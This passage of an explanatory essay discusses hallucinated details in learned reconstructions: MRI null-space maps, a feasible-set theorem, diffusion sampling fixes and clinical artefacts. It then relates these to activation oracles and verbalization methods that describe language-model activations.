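The U-Net's advantage disappeared on the unfamiliar brains, and in one example the U-Net added distinct structures that neither of the other methods produced. The scores compare each method in its own worst regions, so they don't measure overall quality. The marking procedure also uses a cut-off relative to each map, so it can flag regions even in a good reconstruction.

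The maps did separate errors caused by the prior from errors caused by disturbed measurements. The researchers had disturbed the simulated measurements in a way that the reconstruction methods did not model, which put the same false structure into all three reconstructions of one brain. The ordinary error map showed this structure, but the null-space map did not mark it, because the prior had not caused it.

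### The feasible set

The null space includes changes that would turn a brain scan into meaningless noise. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, ask which realistic pictures could have produced a given measurement. They call these pictures the feasible set:

F_y = {x in M : y = f(x) + e for some noise e smaller than ε}

Here M is the set of realistic pictures, f is the forward model, which need not be linear, and ε is the noise limit. The diameter of the feasible set is the largest distance between any two pictures in it.

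Suppose the only realistic pairs that add up to 10 are (7, 3) and (3, 7), which are √32, or about 5.7, apart. Any answer must be at least 2.8 away from one of them. In general, no method can guarantee an error below half the diameter of the set of realistic candidates that match the measurement.

The midpoint, (5, 5), achieves this limit but is not a realistic answer. Its squared error is always 8. If the two realistic pairs are equally likely, a method that returns one of them has a squared error of 0 half the time and 32 the other half, which averages 16. In images, the midpoint is usually a blur. A method that produces sharp, realistic pictures has to choose between the possibilities, and when it chooses wrongly, a viewer can't tell from the picture that it made a choice.

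Iagaru and colleagues prove that small false details are unavoidable for any method that returns only realistic pictures and meets one of two further conditions. The first is that its answer hardly changes when the noise changes. The second is that its answers all fit the measurements and are close together. A method that returns a single picture automatically meets the closeness part of the second condition.

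Suppose the method returns the picture z, and the feasible set has a diameter greater than 2η. Then at least one picture x in the set is more than η away from z, because if every picture were within η of z, no two could be more than 2η apart. If x is the true picture, some permitted noise gives exactly the measurement y, and the method still returns z. The difference z − x is the false detail.

"Small" here means small relative to the diameter. If the measurements allow both a healthy brain and one with a cyst, the false detail could be a cyst. The theorem concerns what can happen for at least one realistic picture. It doesn't establish how often this happens, or that every scan contains a false detail.

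A test with handwritten digits shows how noise enlarges the feasible set. Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to sharpen shrunken digits, leaving out all examples of 1, 3 and 4. No two digits in the collection have exactly the same shrunken version, so without noise the correct answer is unique. The network trained without noise made no hallucinations in the first 100 test images and restored even the digits missing from its training. Networks trained with noise did hallucinate, in one case turning a 4 into a 9, and more noise made this worse. The stronger noise was larger than the difference between the most similar shrunken digits, so the measurements no longer ruled out a wrong digit. The missing training examples became a problem only when the measurements could fit more than one digit.

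For MRI, the researchers looked for details that an eightfold faster scan could miss. They took a detail from one scan, kept only its null-space part, and blended it into another scan. If the result still looked realistic, both versions were plausible originals for nearly the same measurements. This worked for blood vessels and for a cyst near the middle of the brain, and a U-Net's reconstructions showed no trace of the added details. The test worked less clearly for a larger mass, because much of the mass affected the measured frequencies and its null-space part looked quite different from the whole. A reconstruction method that fits the measurements could not have produced that mass if it wasn't there.

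The researchers then swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 suitable pairs. The larger of the U-Net's two errors in each pair was rarely as low as half the distance between the two versions, but it was of a similar size. On satellite images, a different network came much closer to this limit, apparently by producing pictures near the middle of the feasible set and giving up some sharpness.

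The theory is harder to apply to a real patient's scan. Among more than 16,500 brain slices, no two had measurements similar enough for noise to explain the difference, so the researchers generated pairs automatically by swapping ventricles. Any finite collection can only underestimate the diameter. Someone also has to decide which images are realistic. The researchers judged their examples of added details by eye and assumed that the scans with swapped ventricles were realistic.

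### How a false detail survives correction

Many recent methods reconstruct a picture from measurements using a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the diffusion model makes the picture more realistic, and a correction brings it closer to matching the measurements.

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, argue that false details can enter with the first change, before the correction. The correction may not remove them, because it has little effect on content that the measurements barely constrain. When a standard method of this kind sharpened a blurred face, it added part of a pair of glasses.

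The remedy changes only the diffusion model's contribution. At each step, it moves the picture slightly in the direction opposite to the model's proposed change, calculates the change the model would make from there, and applies that change to the picture as it was before the move. This is meant to avoid changes that depend on the exact starting point.

They tested it on faces with a square hole covering about a quarter of the picture. Excluding ties, people preferred the new method in 91.9% of cases without seeing the original face and in 91.1% when they could see it. Because these figures are so similar, much of the improvement may come from removing visibly odd structures, which people can notice without the original. The missing part of the face can only be inferred from the rest of it.

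### New artefacts in clinical scans

In a clinical study that Iagaru and colleagues quote, Hakim and colleagues compared standard brain scans with faster ones reconstructed by Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning tool. The faster scans had good or fair image quality in 94.5% of cases. Their quality matched or exceeded that of the standard version in 95.7% of sequences (the separate series of images that make up an MRI examination).

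But new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. Artefacts were common in the brainstem and the grey matter deep in the brain. Anatomical detail was also worse in several important regions, including the hippocampus and cerebellum. If the percentages describe the same sequences, at least 80% of them had new artefacts but unchanged or better overall quality.

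A new artefact isn't necessarily invented anatomy, and many may have been harmless. The comparison changed both the number of measurements and the method of reconstruction, so it cannot show how many artefacts came from the network's prior. Still, an overall quality rating was a poor guide to whether new artefacts were present.

In two patients, the faster scans had less noise and looked slightly better overall, but showed new spots in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there. As with shifting a camera's sensor, it took new measurements to tell whether a detail in the reconstructed picture was real.

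### Training a language model to describe activations

Interpretability researchers have also begun to use trained networks to read activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trains language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In the paper's example, the target model has been fine-tuned for a game in which it helps the user guess a secret word without saying it. Given the target's activations, the oracle identifies the game and the secret word, "tree".

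The *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) study describes the standard training recipe, which combines three kinds of example:

- questions and answers about activations, from a conversational dataset called LatentQA
- yes-or-no classification tasks
- passages of web text, for which the oracle receives some activations and must predict the words before or after them

Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the oracles, and that even narrowly trained ones could often answer kinds of questions they weren't trained on.

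The activation is the measurement here, and the description is the reconstruction. The prior is everything the describing model has learned, including its knowledge of the world. Unlike an SAE's list of strengths, a description can be wrong about the target because it includes facts the describing model has added. If the target processes a famous athlete's name, the describing model could recover the name from the activation and add the athlete's sport from its own memory. The sport would be correct, but the description would not show that the target has learned it.

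*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a related problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that text alone. Many tests would not distinguish this from reading the target's own conclusions. The third kind of training example may encourage text inversion, since predicting earlier words from activations is a form of text reconstruction. The paper proposes a better conversational dataset, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger signal from the activations, but describes these changes as likely to be only partial solutions.

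### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, test whether descriptions contain anything that the input text does not already provide. They study two earlier methods:

- Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into a language model, which then completes a prompt. If the target and describing models are the same, this needs no extra training.
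- LIT fine-tunes the describing model on LatentQA and gives it the activations of all the tokens at one layer.

The researchers used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. These are the average scores over six kinds of question:

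| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scoring favoured Patchscopes, which produced one answer for each layer of the describing model and got credit if any of them was right. Even so, neither method beat the text-only baseline on average, so a high score on these questions is no evidence that the methods revealed the target's own knowledge. They must still have used the activations, because they never saw the text and had no other way to get the subject of the question.

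Li and colleagues then tested text inversion directly by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from one layer's activations. They gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. Using text reconstructed from the activations of all tokens, the Llama model again matched LIT's average score of 0.64. With text reconstructed from a single activation, the best version scored about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. The activations therefore contained enough of the text to explain LIT's average result, though LIT did better on athletes' sports and positions.

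SAEs trained on randomised networks raised a similar concern, because their latents could reflect the text and not anything the network had learned.

### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, then asked the describing model about each person's country, food, drink, music, sport and board game. They made three versions of the data. In the first, people's attributes matched stereotypes about their names. For the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. For the third, they made up both the names and the attributes.

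LIT identified the country 72% of the time when the attributes were stereotyped, but only 3% of the time when they were shuffled. Given activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, the describing model produced answers that matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. With made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six questions, although the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned the answers.

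The describing model filled in the missing information with what is usually associated with such a name, much as demosaicing fills in colours that usually occur together. The result was convincing when those associations happened to hold.

Li and colleagues next taught the describing model about invented people too, using a version with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. They tested it on a target that had learned the same facts, and on an ordinary Llama model that had never seen them. Averaging their results over the six questions gives:

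| Does the describing model know the facts? | Does the target know them? | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Yes | No | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The top row comes from the earlier version, which had fewer people and more possible answers, so it isn't strictly comparable. The other two rows are the most informative, because the scores were no higher when the target had learned the made-up attributes than when it had not. In the second case, a faithful description of the target should have scored zero. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but even those had to come from the describing model.

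It is less clear from the experiments whether a better method could have succeeded. A linear probe trained on the activations of the target that had learned the facts scored only between 0.18 and 0.38, and guessing among ten answers would score about 0.1. The facts may have been hard to find in those activations, perhaps because the target retrieves them only when they are needed. A describing model cannot report facts that are absent from the activations, though it could still answer "I don't know".

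Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and did not test activation oracles, whose training is more varied. The secret-word example is better evidence than the questions about currencies, because the target model learned the word in fine-tuning and never outputs it. But if the activations come from a conversation full of hints, a describing model could still recover the hints from the activations and infer the word.

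### Comparing the checks

The easiest way to check a scan is to apply the forward model to the reconstructed picture and compare the result with the data. This catches mistakes in the measured part, such as the pair (6, 2) when the sum is 10, but none in the null space. LIT and Patchscopes don't allow this check, because they have no forward model that turns a sentence back into an activation. A sentence can also agree with the activation by accurately describing the text, yet add a false claim about what the target knows.

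Diffusion models can generate many images from the same measurements, and some researchers treat regions where the images differ as uncertain. Iagaru and colleagues warn that these uncertainty estimates are reliable only if the images properly represent the realistic possibilities. Otherwise, a false detail can appear in every image and look certain. Their theorem applies to this case, in which the reconstructions fit the measurements and agree closely even though the feasible set is much wider.

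For verbal descriptions, the natural comparison is between describing models with different knowledge, but this is difficult so far. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six kinds of question, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama read its own. Several answers from one describing model, as in Patchscopes, don't provide this comparison because they all draw on the same knowledge.

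The most informative check uses inputs for which only the activations could reveal the answer. Li and colleagues suggest finding texts where the target and the describing model give different answers. If the describing model switches to the target's answer after receiving the activations, it is probably using them. Researchers can also keep the text the same and change the information stored in the target, as in the last two rows of the table above. An accurate description should change with the target, while one based on the text or the describing model's memory should stay the same.

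Researchers can run both tests only with facts they already know, just as they can compute a null-space map only with the true picture. A describing model that passes both tests on invented biographies could still fill in its own assumptions when someone asks it about a goal or belief that nobody planted.
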